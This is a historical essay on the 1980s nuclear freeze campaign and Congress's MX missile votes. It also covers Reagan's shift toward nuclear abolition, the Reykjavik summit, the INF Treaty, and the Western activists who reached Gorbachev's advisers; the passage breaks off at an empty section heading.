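The next debate ran from March to May 1983, taking 42 hours on six days. Much of it concerned whether the resolution would bind the president, a question its own managers had trouble answering. Mackay reports in *The nuclear freeze resolution* that Robert Michel, the House Republican leader, compared embracing the resolution to embracing "50 pounds of jello". Shortly before the final vote, Reagan's supporters won an amendment, by 221 to 203, requiring arms reductions to follow the freeze within a "reasonable" period. Both sides understood this to mean that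 the freeze would lapse if the reductions did not come in time, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*.

The House passed the resolution on 4 May by 278 votes to 149. Michel announced that the pure freeze had lost. Kehler thought the amendments had left it "basically intact", and he was right on the point that had divided the House in 1982, because the freeze still came before the reductions. But he passed over the clause on modernisation, which said that nothing in the resolution would prevent the United States from modernising and deploying its weapons before both countries had ratified an agreement. The resolution had no legal force, so the clause mattered only politically, by assuring members that they could vote for both the freeze and new missiles.

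In the Senate, Kennedy offered the freeze as an amendment to another measure on 31 October. According to Voteview, senators voted 58 to 40 to table it, which killed it without a vote on its merits. The 40 votes against tabling were twice the number of sponsors he had found in early 1982, but far short of the 67 that a treaty would need.

### Voting for the freeze and the MX

On 24 May 1983, twenty days after passing the freeze, the House voted 239 to 186 to release money for the MX missile. The Senate agreed the next day by 59 to 39. Furious campaigners used the label "freeze phonies" for members who had supported both the freeze and the missile.

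Kehler remembered that most of the members who voted for the freeze later voted for the MX missile. The vote totals suggest a smaller share. Even if all 186 votes against the missile came from supporters of the freeze, 92 supporters did not vote against it. No more than ten members missed the MX vote, so at least 82 must have voted for both. The true number was probably not much higher, because most of the 149 opponents of the freeze presumably wanted the missile. So probably about a third of the freeze's House supporters voted for the MX, more than enough to decide the vote.

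These members could point out that the freeze was supposed to be mutual and that the Soviet Union had not agreed to stop anything. The Markey aide said many of them saw no contradiction in paying for weapons while Moscow was still building its own. Polls had found that many voters wanted both a military build-up and arms control. Reagan made the second vote easier by presenting the missile as a contribution to disarmament. In a statement held by the Reagan Library (1983), he thanked the House for helping to "reduce the level of nuclear weapons".

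Kehler guessed that fewer than a hundred members, and perhaps only 50, thought a freeze was a good idea. He thought the others had given their constituents "a free, throwaway vote" on something they expected never to happen. He also blamed the campaign for telling its supporters that two thirds of the House was with them. Nobody can check his estimate, but the MX vote is better evidence of what members would do when they had something to lose. Les AuCoin, an Oregon Democrat, warned colleagues at the time that no strategic weapon had ever been permanently cancelled after reaching that stage of funding. The missile had gone into production by the time Southern Changes' *Southerners in Congress Save the MX* (1984) reported his warning.

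### How far Congress cut the MX

Congress was fighting over the MX missile before the freeze reached the floor. The main difficulty was where to put it. A missile in a fixed silo might not survive a Soviet attack, so planners considered dozens of alternatives, including dropping it from aircraft and hiding it in beer trucks. In March 1982 a Senate subcommittee voted 9 to 0 to withhold production money until the administration chose a suitable site. Lowenthal and Freedman list this among objections to Reagan's programme that were unrelated to the freeze.

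In December 1982 the House cut $988 million for building the MX missile. The Christian Science Monitor's *On the MX, Congress follows public* called this the first time in memory that either chamber had voted against a nuclear weapon, and linked it to the recent elections as well as the fear of nuclear war. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, credited the freeze movement with stimulating the first successful revolt against a major weapons programme in American history. But they added that Congress had only held up the money for five missiles until it received a basing plan it could approve. Congress voted its approval in May 1983.

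Support for the missile then shrank. In July the House voted 220 to 207 against cutting production money, and on 1 November, the day after the Senate tabled the freeze, it did so again by only 217 to 208. In May 1985 the Senate voted 78 to 20 to allow no more than 50 missiles unless the administration found a better way to base them. That September Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger told Congress that he had "no problem" with 50, plus 21 for tests and spares.

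Sources describe the limit of 50 missiles as a cut of either three quarters or half, because they start from different plans. Carter had wanted 200 missiles, which the Air Force would move among 4,600 shelters, according to *Peacekeeper Launch*, a history of the missile. Zwart (2012) and Wittner both measure the cut from that figure, and Wittner writes that Reagan got only 50 of 200. But Reagan had dropped Carter's plan. His message of 22 November 1982 announced a decision to deploy 100 (Reagan Library, 1982), and his spokesman still gave 100 as the full number in March 1985. Congress therefore halved Reagan's programme, and Reagan had dropped the other hundred missiles before the freeze resolutions came to a vote.

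Refusing even half of the MX missiles was an unusual defeat for a president, though it made little difference to the arsenal. Richard Betts, an analyst at the Brookings Institution, pointed out in the Los Angeles Times' *Did Senate Vote Deal Fatal Blow to Future of MX?* that each MX would carry ten warheads and replace an older missile that carried three. Fifty of them would therefore add 350 warheads to a stockpile of 10,000 or more, an increase he called "pretty trivial". By the same arithmetic, the 50 that Congress refused would have added another 350.

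### The charge of co-optation

Maar argues that politicians used the popularity of the freeze to win elections while weakening the resolution and compromising on it. He thinks Markey and Hatfield were probably sincere, but that many of their colleagues supported the idea without the same commitment. He places his work with David Meyer's *A Winter of Discontent* (1990) among the studies that judge the freeze effective, but says the movement became a victim of its own success.

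The charge of co-optation fits some of the people involved much better than others. Jackson-Warner is the clearest case, since it attached the word "freeze" to a policy of building first. Maar found a memo in which James Cicconi, a White House aide, advised adopting "freeze language" because the administration would otherwise "not succeed in co-opting any significant part" of the movement. Kennedy and Markey gave campaigners a weaker text than they wanted, but kept the demand for a halt and fought for it on the floor. The members who voted for both the freeze and the MX are harder to place. Their freeze vote answered the pressure from home without committing them to anything, which may be why many of them cast it.

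Kehler put part of the blame on the campaign. He recalled very few complaints within the campaign before 1983 that it was being co-opted. He later thought the trouble started when campaigners broke the freeze into "little bite-sized pieces" that Congress might accept. In his view, lobbyists have to work with Congress as it is, but a citizens' movement has to keep asking for the whole thing because otherwise nobody will. Some local activists wished they had never worked with Congress at all. The Markey aide disagreed, saying that presidents dominate foreign policy and that few people in Washington had expected the resolution to produce a freeze treaty. They had hoped it would push Reagan to negotiate some kind of treaty.

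Defenders of the congressional alliance can also point to the MX missile. The movement probably helped make possible the December 1982 vote, which came a month after its victories at the polls. It seems to have contributed less to the 1985 cap of 50 missiles. By then its influence was fading, and the basing problem remained unsolved. One Air Force officer told the Los Angeles Times that constituents were pressing the missile's usual supporters in Congress about the budget deficit. Markey's aide credited the freeze and the wider arms control movement with the cap, but a Congress worried about money and vulnerable silos might well have imposed it anyway.

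The record only partly supports a further claim, that Congress made money for the missile depend on real arms talks. The condition Congress wrote into law in December 1982 concerned basing. In the autumn of 1984 it required two more votes in each chamber before releasing money for further missiles, which gave the administration a reason to show progress with Moscow. But those votes came in March 1985, two weeks after talks had opened in Geneva, and the talks helped the case for funding the missile. The Los Angeles Times' *House Votes MX Funding, 219-213* reported that Les Aspin, the Democrat who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, said it would be "crazy" to take something away from American negotiators at that point. Patricia Schroeder, a Colorado Democrat on the same committee, replied that releasing the money was like opening 14 boxes of chocolates before going on a diet. The House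 released it by six votes.

### The 1984 election

Local support for the freeze had crossed party lines, and Kehler recalled polls showing little difference between Republicans and Democrats. In Congress, however, it became largely a Democratic cause. The campaign's hopes for 1984 therefore rested on the Democratic Party, which adopted part of its programme. The draft platform proposed "temporary, verifiable, and mutual moratoria" on underground nuclear tests and tests of space weapons, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Highlights of the Democratic draft platform* (1984). The movement had also asked for a halt to production and deployment.

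The party's candidate, Walter Mondale, promised a somewhat broader "quick freeze" that covered new ballistic missiles. But he also supported new nuclear-armed Trident submarines, the stealth bomber, cruise missiles and the small, mobile Midgetman missile, as the Christian Science Monitor reported that October. A full freeze would have stopped most of these. Kehler had questioned Mondale in person and left thinking, "He's with us." But in public Mondale hedged, and in the debates he tried so hard to sound tough that Reagan, in Kehler's view, came out looking like the peace candidate. Reagan had spent the previous year talking about a defence that would make nuclear weapons obsolete, and had softened his language about the Soviet Union.

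Reagan won 49 of the 50 states in 1984. Freeze Voter '84, the movement's electoral arm, could not turn the freeze issue against him, though the Markey aide thought it had been effective in some House and Senate races. The aide doubted that any issue could have won Mondale the election. The freeze campaign's national conference had record attendance that December, but Kehler later said the campaign's political influence began to unravel with the election.

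## Reagan's private wish to abolish nuclear weapons

Reagan, who beat Mondale, wanted to go much further than a freeze. He hoped to eliminate nuclear weapons altogether, an aim that historians call nuclear abolitionism, and for a few minutes in October 1986 he and Gorbachev agreed to do it. He was an ally of the freeze movement in its most distant aim, but he fought it over nearly everything closer. He had begun a huge military build-up and told Americans that Soviet agents were behind the movement.

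### What Reagan believed before 1981

In December 1945 Reagan, then a film actor and a liberal Democrat, planned to read an antinuclear poem at a rally in Hollywood. His studio, Warner Brothers, told him his contract did not allow it. Lettow (2006), in *President Reagan's Legacy and U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy*, treats the episode as an early sign of an antinuclear conviction that survived Reagan's move to the right. By 1963 Reagan was arguing that the United States should pursue an arms race, because the Soviet economy could not sustain one and Moscow would therefore have to accept deep arms cuts.

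Reagan first learned about missile defence in 1967, when he visited the Livermore weapons laboratory. He liked the idea but did not endorse the technology he saw there, which used nuclear explosions to destroy incoming missiles. He later objected to mutual assured destruction, the theory that neither side will attack if each can destroy the other in return. He disliked the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted missile defences and so kept the United States and the Soviet Union vulnerable. According to Lettow, he came to believe that the biblical story of Armageddon foretold a nuclear war, but that people could still avoid it.

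Lettow, an admirer of Reagan, told this story in a lecture on Reagan's birthday. The last step in his summary of the 1963 argument, from deep cuts to zero, is his own reading of what Reagan intended. Firmer evidence comes from the minutes of a National Security Planning Group meeting in December 1984, quoted in War on the Rocks, which record that Reagan's "goal is the total elimination of nuclear weapons". Reagan had won his last election by then, and most of his advisers thought abolition unwise, so he had little to gain by pretending.

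### Hawkish appointees and a campaign against the freeze

Reagan filled his administration with people who distrusted arms control. Wittner reports in Boston Review that by November 1981 it included 32 members of the Committee on the Present Danger, a hawkish group that had led the opposition to Carter's arms control efforts. Reagan himself was a member. So was Richard Perle, who became an assistant secretary of defence and told the press that he did not believe treaties with the Russians would produce a safer world. The group's founder, Eugene Rostow, took over the government's arms control agency.

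In line with his appointments, Reagan proposed to raise defence spending from $162 billion in 1981 to $343 billion in 1986, while cutting 83 social programmes (Peterson 2011, *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?*). In October 1981 he said publicly that a nuclear war might stay limited to Europe, which alarmed Europeans in particular.

As the freeze movement grew, the White House organised against it. From the spring of 1982 McFarlane chaired a group drawn from the CIA, the armed forces and several departments. *The SDI* (Santese, 2023) identifies it as the Nuclear Arms Control Information Policy Group. McFarlane told its members and their deputies to make at least four public appearances each within thirty days. In every city they were to speak at a college, to a civic group, on drive-time radio and on a talk show. The group's guidelines also advised Reagan to show that he feared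 nuclear war as much as the public did.

Other aides looked for ways to split the movement. The Catholic bishops had endorsed the freeze, so officials discussed drawing attention to abortion, which one memo called a "public relations goldmine". They also hoped to enlist evangelical Christians, whom they assumed to be on their side, but Peterson points out that evangelicals supported the freeze by three to one, about the same margin as other Americans.

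In November 1982 Reagan said there was "no question" that foreign agents had helped create the movement. His press office cited State Department reports and articles in *Reader's Digest* and two conservative magazines. An FBI report released in March 1983 found that Moscow did not "directly control or manipulate" the freeze campaign. Reagan also claimed that the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev was the first to propose a freeze, in February 1981, but Hatfield had proposed one in 1979.

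Reagan's diary gives no sign of private sympathy for the protesters. His entry for 12 June 1982, the day of the great New York rally, mentions a speech he was writing, the rain at Camp David and "the world's worst movie", but not the rally. That omission proves little, but in December 1983 he wrote that he wished "some of our pacifist loud talkers" could hear a briefing he had just had on Soviet war plans. He seems to have thought the protesters didn't know the facts.

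### An hour with Helen Caldicott

One of those protesters, Helen Caldicott, had already tried to convince Reagan in person. Caldicott was an Australian doctor who headed Physicians for Social Responsibility, an American group that campaigned against nuclear weapons. After she gave a speech at the Playboy mansion, Reagan's daughter, Patti Davis, told her that she might be the only person who could change his mind about nuclear war. Davis arranged for the two to meet at the White House on 6 December 1982.

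Caldicott described the meeting two decades later in Democracy Now!'s *Helen Caldicott on the Nuclear Race*. She and Reagan talked for an hour and a quarter with only Davis present. He said he too was afraid of nuclear war, but wanted to prevent it by building more weapons. She corrected his facts and held his hand when he became flustered. He then read out notes describing freeze supporters as Soviet agents or KGB dupes. When she said this came from *Reader's Digest*, he said it came from his intelligence files. Caldicott left convinced that she could not influence him.

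Reagan's diary entry for that day supports her first impression. He found her "a nice, caring person" who knew "an awful lot of things that aren't true", and complained that he "couldn't get through her fixation". He had spent most of the day lobbying members of Congress for the MX. Within the week he again suggested in public that freeze supporters might be helping the Soviet Union without knowing it.

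Neither Reagan nor Caldicott persuaded the other at the meeting. They already agreed that nuclear war would be a catastrophe. They disagreed about whether more weapons made it more likely, and arguing over facts and figures didn't settle that. Norman Cousins had much more success with Kennedy, but Cousins could offer a private line to Khrushchev, which Kennedy wanted. Reagan had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons long before he met Caldicott, though she later wondered whether she had influenced him, because he came so close to abolition in 1986.

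### The zero option

Demonstrators in Europe influenced Reagan's policy earlier and more than Caldicott did. When NATO chose in 1979 to base new American missiles in Europe, it also offered to negotiate over the Soviet SS-20s. Reagan's new administration was divided over whether to negotiate. As Wittner recounts in *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, Reagan's first national security adviser objected to European "blackmail", but in May 1981, after a visit from the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, Reagan agreed to talks.

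Perle suggested that the administration propose the zero option, under which the United States would cancel its new missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped all its intermediate-range ones. Secretary of State Alexander Haig objected that this was "not negotiable", since Moscow would be giving up missiles it already had in return for a promise. Weinberger wanted the American missiles in Europe and was afraid the Soviets would accept. He came to support the proposal, and Reagan announced it on 18 November 1981, timing his speech for a European audience.

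Several officials later said that the zero option's designers had expected Moscow to refuse it. Thomas Graham of the arms control agency called it "a formula for stalemate", and the directive that made it policy gave American negotiators no fallback position. Lettow insists that Reagan meant it. Peterson reports that Reagan preferred it to a State Department plan that would have left each side up to 100 launchers, partly because zero was easier to explain and partly because he wanted reductions. These accounts can both be true, since Perle could have proposed the deal because he expected a refusal even if Reagan supported it because he hoped Moscow would agree.

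The evidence that protest influenced the zero option is unusually good. Reagan admitted in his memoirs that it "sprang out of the realities of nuclear politics in Western Europe", and mentioned the thousands of people in the streets. McFarlane and Edwin Meese, another close adviser, made the same connection. On the evening of the speech, Richard Burt, a State Department official, joked to the British activist Mary Kaldor that the idea had come from her movement's banners, whose slogan, "No cruise, no Pershing, no SS-20", did match the proposal.

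The protests continued to affect the American position. In late 1982 Shultz, who had replaced Haig, warned Reagan that the allies could not hold out against public pressure unless Washington made reasonable offers. By March 1983 he had persuaded Reagan to propose an interim deal in which both sides would keep equal numbers of missiles. Moscow refused, and the first American missiles arrived that November. The European movement had failed to stop the deployment, which mattered most to it, even though Washington had offered its central demand.

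### New language about nuclear war

On 26 February 1982 Reagan had his first full briefing on the American plan for nuclear war. The outline, described in the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War*, estimated that a massive Soviet attack could kill 80 million Americans. At a news conference on 31 March he said that a nuclear war would have no winners. On 17 April he told those who protested against nuclear war "I'm with you" and said that such a war "cannot be won and must never be fought".

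The timing fits two explanations. The briefing may have shaken him, though there is no known record of his reaction. But Kennedy and Hatfield had introduced the freeze resolution on 10 March, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Protracted Nuclear War* attributes the new language to a political backlash against earlier talk of winning. The plans did not change, and in May Reagan signed a directive that endorsed Pentagon guidance on how to fight a long nuclear war. If horror at the briefing had been the main cause, the guidance would probably have changed along with the speeches.

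The administration was pleased with the new language. After Reagan's trip to Europe in June, the head of the US Information Agency reported that audiences had been struck most by his understanding of the peace movement's fears. But Terry Dolan, a conservative organiser, complained to the White House that it had not co-opted the peace movement: "The 'peace' movement has co-opted the administration." Dolan was exaggerating, but Reagan had committed himself to some extent, and he and Gorbachev repeated the April sentence in a joint statement in 1985.

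In May 1982 Reagan also proposed talks on long-range weapons. He called them START, for strategic arms reduction talks, to distinguish them from earlier talks that had only limited the weapons. Santese argues that voters, Congress and NATO governments made him announce the proposal before he had completed the build-up he thought should come first. McFarlane similarly said that to get money for weapons, "you had to have an arms control policy worthy of the name".

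### A shield against missiles

On 23 March 1983, a week after the House opened its debate on the freeze, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on defences against ballistic missiles. He asked scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Two weeks earlier he had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire".

Lettow presents SDI as Reagan's own idea. Reagan kept the State and Defense departments out of the preparations because he expected them to obstruct it, and he took a large part in drafting the speech announcing it. Unlike any of his advisers, he believed that a defence against missiles would make countries willing to bargain away all their nuclear weapons, and that the United States could then share the defence with everyone.

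Santese stresses domestic politics. Congress was due to vote on the MX again in May, and Reagan's popularity was falling. The speech used the movement's vocabulary, as the White House group had advised the year before. Santese infers the motive from these circumstances, which are suggestive but can't explain why Reagan chose missile defence in particular. The visit to Livermore explains that better. The political trouble of early 1983 probably explains why he announced the programme when he did, despite the doubts of much of his government.

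Reagan's SDI speech hurt the movement whatever its motive. The freeze campaign found it hard to rouse people against a research project, so it added SDI to its fact sheets but held no public events about it in 1983. Gallup asked its last question about the freeze in September 1984 and then began asking about SDI. The speech was effective co-optation because it took over the movement's hope of ending the nuclear danger and lowered the pressure for a freeze. The case is unusual because Reagan apparently believed what he was saying.

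### The winter of 1983

Relations with Moscow were at their worst that autumn. In September Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. In early November Soviet leaders thought a NATO exercise might be preparation for a nuclear strike.

Between these events Reagan saw a television film, *The Day After*, in which a nuclear war destroys Lawrence, Kansas. He wrote in his diary on 10 October that it left him "greatly depressed". He concluded that the country must do everything it could "to have a deterrent", though some accounts treat the film as a turning point. On 18 November, two days before about 100 million Americans watched the broadcast, he called the film antinuclear propaganda in his diary. He wrote that the White House would "take it over" and say it showed "why we must keep on doing what we're doing".

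The same entry describes "a most sobering experience", a briefing by Weinberger and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs on the complete plan for responding to a nuclear attack. Reagan had sat through a full briefing the year before, so this one can't have been a complete revelation. More importantly, he wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that Washington ought to tell them nobody intended to do so. This gave him a reason to talk to the Soviet leaders without having to think better of them. He and Shultz had just discussed setting up a small group of experts to help open channels to Moscow.

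On 16 January 1984 Reagan gave a televised speech about the "common interests" of the United States and the Soviet Union, "foremost among them" avoiding war and reducing arms. He said he supported a zero option for all nuclear arms. He wrote the ending himself, about a Soviet couple, Ivan and Anya, who shelter from the rain with an American couple, Jim and Sally. Jack Matlock, who drafted the rest, later said that the administration wanted Soviet leaders to take the speech seriously. When Matlock joined the White House staff some months before the speech, officials told him that "the president's decided it's time to negotiate". If Matlock remembered correctly, Reagan made that decision before the November briefing and perhaps before the film.

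### Reykjavik

The Soviet leaders of 1984 were old and ill, and little came of the speech until Gorbachev took power in March 1985. In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed to abolish all nuclear weapons by 2000. Many American officials dismissed the plan as propaganda, but Reagan welcomed it, according to the National Security Archive (2016). Shultz told his department's arms control experts to start working out what a world without nuclear weapons would mean. He said he knew that many of them opposed the idea, but that the president disagreed.

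Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik, Iceland, on 11 and 12 October 1986. *Cold War* (1986), the US State Department's record of their last session, shows how they reached agreement on abolition and then lost it. Both sides were ready to keep to the ABM Treaty for ten years and to halve their long-range weapons in the first five. For the second five years, the Americans proposed eliminating ballistic missiles, which would have left both sides with their bombers. Gorbachev wanted to eliminate all strategic weapons, including bombers. As they discussed the difference, Reagan said it would be fine with him if they eliminated all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev said, "We can do that." Shultz said, "Let's do it." They agreed that their negotiators would draft a treaty and that Gorbachev could come to the United States to sign it.

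Gorbachev then returned to SDI, saying he would sign only if the United States kept its SDI research and testing inside laboratories for the ten years. Reagan answered that researchers eventually have to test their work outdoors, and that he had promised the American people not to give up SDI. He also feared that a "madman" might one day build nuclear weapons again. Reagan believed the shield would make it safe to give up the weapons. He compared it to keeping gas masks after a ban on poison gas, and did so often enough that Gorbachev protested he had heard about the gas masks ten times.

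Gorbachev feared that, while the Soviet arsenal was shrinking, weapons the United States had tested in space might let it attack first and then stop whatever missiles the Soviet Union had left. Reagan asked why anyone should object to a defence against missiles that would no longer exist. Gorbachev said that if he went home having allowed tests outside the laboratory, people would call him a "dummy" and not a leader. Reagan asked him to give way as a personal favour, but Gorbachev said it was a matter of principle, and they left without an agreement.

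Reagan and Gorbachev gave up an agreement on abolition over tests of SDI, a missile shield that might never have worked. Neither had a very good military reason to hold out. *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006) notes that Soviet scientists had already told Gorbachev that decoys and extra warheads could defeat the shield cheaply. Reagan admitted during the talks that the United States might never build it because of the cost.

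Public opinion had helped to bring Reagan to Iceland. His chief of staff, Donald Regan, recalled that delaying the meeting could have had "incalculable consequences in terms of world opinion". But at the meeting Reagan complained to Gorbachev about domestic critics on the right, who he said were "kicking his brains out". He said that accepting the limit on SDI would hurt him badly at home. He had taught his own supporters to care about SDI, which made it harder to trade away.

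An agreement at Reykjavik might not have survived in Washington anyway. The follow-up directive Reagan signed on 3 November left out what he and Shultz had said about abolishing nuclear weapons and kept only the goal of eliminating ballistic missiles. The Joint Chiefs quickly replied that even this would require large increases in spending on conventional forces. On 30 October Soviet leaders had discussed allowing tests in the air and on the ground, though still not in space. But by then Reagan was about to lose some of his closest aides and much of his popularity in the Iran-Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran.

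HuffPost's *Did Reagan Favor Abolishing Nuclear Weapons?* questions whether Reagan really wanted abolition. It argues that he could not honestly have accepted Gorbachev's limit on testing because the United States was already testing SDI components in space, and that he must have had a better reason for refusing than a system decades away. Perhaps he did, but he had defended SDI for three years as the route to a world without nuclear weapons, and he gave the same explanation in private at Reykjavik. He himself raised the elimination of all nuclear weapons in the last session there, which would have been strange if he wanted to avoid it.

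### Ratifying the INF Treaty

In February 1987 Gorbachev offered to negotiate on intermediate-range missiles without first settling SDI. His offer revived the zero option, which the United States could hardly refuse because it had proposed it. Shultz thought that backing out after defending zero through years of protest would be "political dynamite". Several of the proposal's original supporters were dismayed. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, admitted she had gone along with it "in the hope that the Soviets would never accept". The British and West German governments dropped their objections only under American pressure. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in December 1987, agreeing to eliminate ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

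The Senate still had to approve the treaty. The Conservative Caucus, a lobbying group, called it "appeasement" in full-page advertisements. Robert Dole, the Senate Republican leader, accused Reagan of "stuffing this treaty down the throats of our allies", and Jesse Helms, a Republican from North Carolina, accused the administration of misrepresenting it. Shultz reported to Reagan that "the real opposition was all from the GOP side". In May 1988 the Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5.

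Reagan's personal contribution is easiest to see in the treaty's ratification. Democrats had a majority in the Senate but not two thirds, so a treaty needed a good number of Republican votes. Carter had been unable to get SALT II through a Senate his own party controlled. Mondale would surely have wanted an agreement on missiles in Europe, but as president he would have faced the same conservatives without Reagan's standing among them. Kennedy had needed to promise the generals more weapons in 1963 to protect himself from the charge of weakness, a charge few people could make against Reagan.

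### Historians and the change of course

George H. W. Bush, Reagan's vice president and successor, credited the treaties to "peace through strength". "We didn't listen to the nuclear freeze crowd," he said in 1992. Wittner counts the Cold War historian John Lewis Gaddis among the scholars who took a similar view. One solid point in its favour is that the United States would have had no comparable missiles to trade in 1987 if NATO had given in to the protesters and kept the missiles out of Europe. But former Soviet leaders, including Gorbachev, have denied that American military power overawed them. Strength is also a poor explanation for START, since Shultz and Frank Carlucci, who later became defence secretary, said that Washington wanted those talks partly because it could not get its land-based missiles deployed.

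Lettow accepts much of the argument from strength but traces it to Reagan's private convictions. These convictions best explain SDI and Reykjavik, where Reagan went against nearly all his advisers and voters weren't asking him to go so far. They don't explain why he took sixteen months to propose talks on long-range weapons, or why he did so just as the freeze was spreading quickly through town meetings.

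Two scholars place the turning point in early 1984, before Gorbachev came to power, but disagree about the cause. The political scientist Beth Fischer, in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), argues that the scares of late 1983 made Reagan afraid of an accidental nuclear war. Reagan's diary supports her in showing his new concern about Soviet fears, but it doesn't show that the film turned him against his own policy. Donaghy, in *The Second Cold War*, puts more weight on the election. In his view, international events and the hope of domestic gain together moved Carter to the right in his fourth year as president and Reagan to the centre in his.

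The election explains a good deal of Reagan's conduct in 1984. Richard Wirthlin, who planned the campaign, recalled that fear of nuclear war remained "a huge vulnerability". In September, after Mondale had attacked him for never holding a summit, Reagan received the Soviet foreign minister at the White House. The election explains the January speech less well. In Cooper (2025), *Roundtable*, the political scientist Andrew Busch says that economic recovery and the invasion of Grenada had already set up Reagan's victory, and that Grenada had lifted his approval above 50 percent for the first time since 1981. Reagan may have felt less secure than he looks in hindsight. But he could not run again after 1984, so the wish for another term cannot explain Reykjavik or the INF Treaty.

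Wittner believes that antinuclear pressure made disarmament a priority for Reagan, both directly and through Congress, NATO governments and Gorbachev. The main objection, from Peterson, is that Wittner gives the movement too much credit, because the freeze campaign had lost its force before the 1984 election and failed to influence policy in the second term, when the treaties came. Peterson is right about the campaign's decline. Shultz did warn Reagan after the election that Congress would not fund important weapons "without meaningful negotiations", but this shows only slight influence for so large a movement.

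The zero option is a better answer to Peterson. It was American policy by the end of 1981, before the freeze had reached Congress, and it was still on offer when Gorbachev took it up more than five years later. A movement can fade and leave behind a proposal that its opponents are too embarrassed to withdraw. However, European protesters were mostly responsible for this one, so Americans who credit the freeze campaign with the INF Treaty are crediting the wrong movement.

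The historian Stephanie Freeman, who has written a book about abolitionists in and out of government, argues in Strategic Visions' *A Conversation with Dr. Stephanie Freeman* (2024) that activists and leaders together moved the superpowers from limiting nuclear weapons to reducing them. She also argues that Reagan and Gorbachev paid attention to activists because they had the same ultimate aim. Reagan even mentioned Caldicott in later National Security Council meetings. But as Freeman acknowledges, he brought up the activists to argue for his own strategy over theirs, so these remarks show that he was listening but not that anyone had persuaded him.

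Freeman's explanation works best for the INF Treaty as a whole. Protest made the zero option useful to officials who did not want it to succeed. A more conventional Republican, such as Bush, might well have made the same offer in 1981 for the same reasons. But in 1987 he might have been more willing to listen to Thatcher and look for a way out. Reagan did not want a way out of a proposal to scrap missiles, and he was willing to fight his own party for it.

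## Gorbachev and the activists who reached his advisers

Reagan could fight for the INF Treaty because Gorbachev had made him an offer worth accepting. By then Gorbachev had been surprising Western governments for almost two years. He stopped Soviet nuclear tests in the summer of 1985, and in January 1986 he proposed that every country give up its nuclear weapons by 2000. Western campaigners wanted a test ban, abolition and an end to the missiles in Europe, and some of them knew Gorbachev's advisers. Their influence varied a good deal between decisions.

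### New thinking

Gorbachev knew little about nuclear weapons when he took power in March 1985. He had been the party secretary for agriculture, and the general secretary and the defence minister kept the details of the arsenal to themselves. The historian Vladislav Zubok, writing in Boston Review, thinks this inexperience helped, because Gorbachev had no personal stake in the arms race. Gorbachev later recalled that he refused to press the button "even for training purposes" during a drill that simulated an American attack.

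Gorbachev called his foreign policy doctrine "new thinking". It held that nobody can win a nuclear war and that no country can make itself safe by making others less so. Anatoly Chernyaev, his foreign policy assistant from February 1986, lists its other principles in *Gorbachev's Foreign Policy*, including the gradual elimination of nuclear weapons and the freedom of every people to choose its own political system. Most of these ideas were familiar abroad. As Holloway explains in *Moving to Globalization*, the novelty was that a Soviet leader gave up Lenin's view of world politics as a struggle between capital and labour.

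Earlier Soviet leaders had also said that nobody could win a nuclear war, yet they kept building weapons to match and, if possible, surpass the American arsenal. But if security did not depend on matching the other side missile for missile, Moscow could accept a treaty that required it to give up more missiles than Washington did.

Participants disagree about where the doctrine came from. Gorbachev (2021), in *Perestroika and New Thinking*, credits Albert Einstein, Bertrand Russell, the anti-war movements of the 1950s and 1960s, and a commission led by the Swedish politician Olof Palme. Chernyaev traces it to Gorbachev's conscience and his sense that the old policy had failed. He says scholars at the Soviet research institutes contributed ideas such as indivisible security only after Gorbachev had set the course. Gorbachev was writing more than thirty years later and chose prestigious influences,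 while Chernyaev was defending the originality of his former boss.

The dates somewhat weaken Chernyaev's account. Zubok found that well-placed analysts in Moscow were already writing about "new thinking" in 1982 and 1983, and that Georgi Shakhnazarov, a party official who later advised Gorbachev, was defending the idea of global interdependence in print. Holloway's view seems about right. The institutes employed people who had thought about these problems and were ready when Gorbachev asked, though they did not give him a finished doctrine.

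### Doctors, physicists and peace researchers

Some of those people had been talking to Westerners for years. In 1980 the American cardiologist Bernard Lown and the Soviet cardiologist Evgeny Chazov founded International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), which argued that doctors could do almost nothing for the victims of a nuclear attack. The group won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985. Chazov also treated the Soviet leaders, so IPPNW had direct access to them, though they would not necessarily follow his advice on nuclear weapons.

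In 1982, Palme's commission of politicians and experts from East and West published a report on what it called common security. One member was Georgi Arbatov, who ran the Soviet institute that studied the United States and Canada. His deputy, Andrei Kokoshin, joined a group on conventional forces at the Pugwash conferences. Peace researchers in West Germany and Denmark gave the group designs for armies that could defend a country but not invade one.

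The physicist Evgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, was the most important adviser on nuclear testing. He helped lead a committee of Soviet scientists against the nuclear threat, which the government had set up to expand its controlled contacts with Western supporters of a nuclear freeze. The American physicist Frank von Hippel, one of those supporters, writes that the Americans building ties with Velikhov in 1983 and 1984 did not know he belonged to the "brain trust" of Gorbachev, the future Soviet leader (von Hippel, 2013).

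After his first summit with Reagan, in Geneva in November 1985, Gorbachev brought Velikhov, Arbatov and the space scientist Roald Sagdeev into his inner group of advisers. *Working with Gorbachev's Advisors to End the Nuclear Arms Race* (von Hippel and Kurokawa, 2021) describes the group's work on disarmament as part of a larger effort to reform the Soviet Union and bring it into the world economy. This larger goal gave the advisers their own reason to listen to Western scientists.

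### A moratorium that Washington did not join

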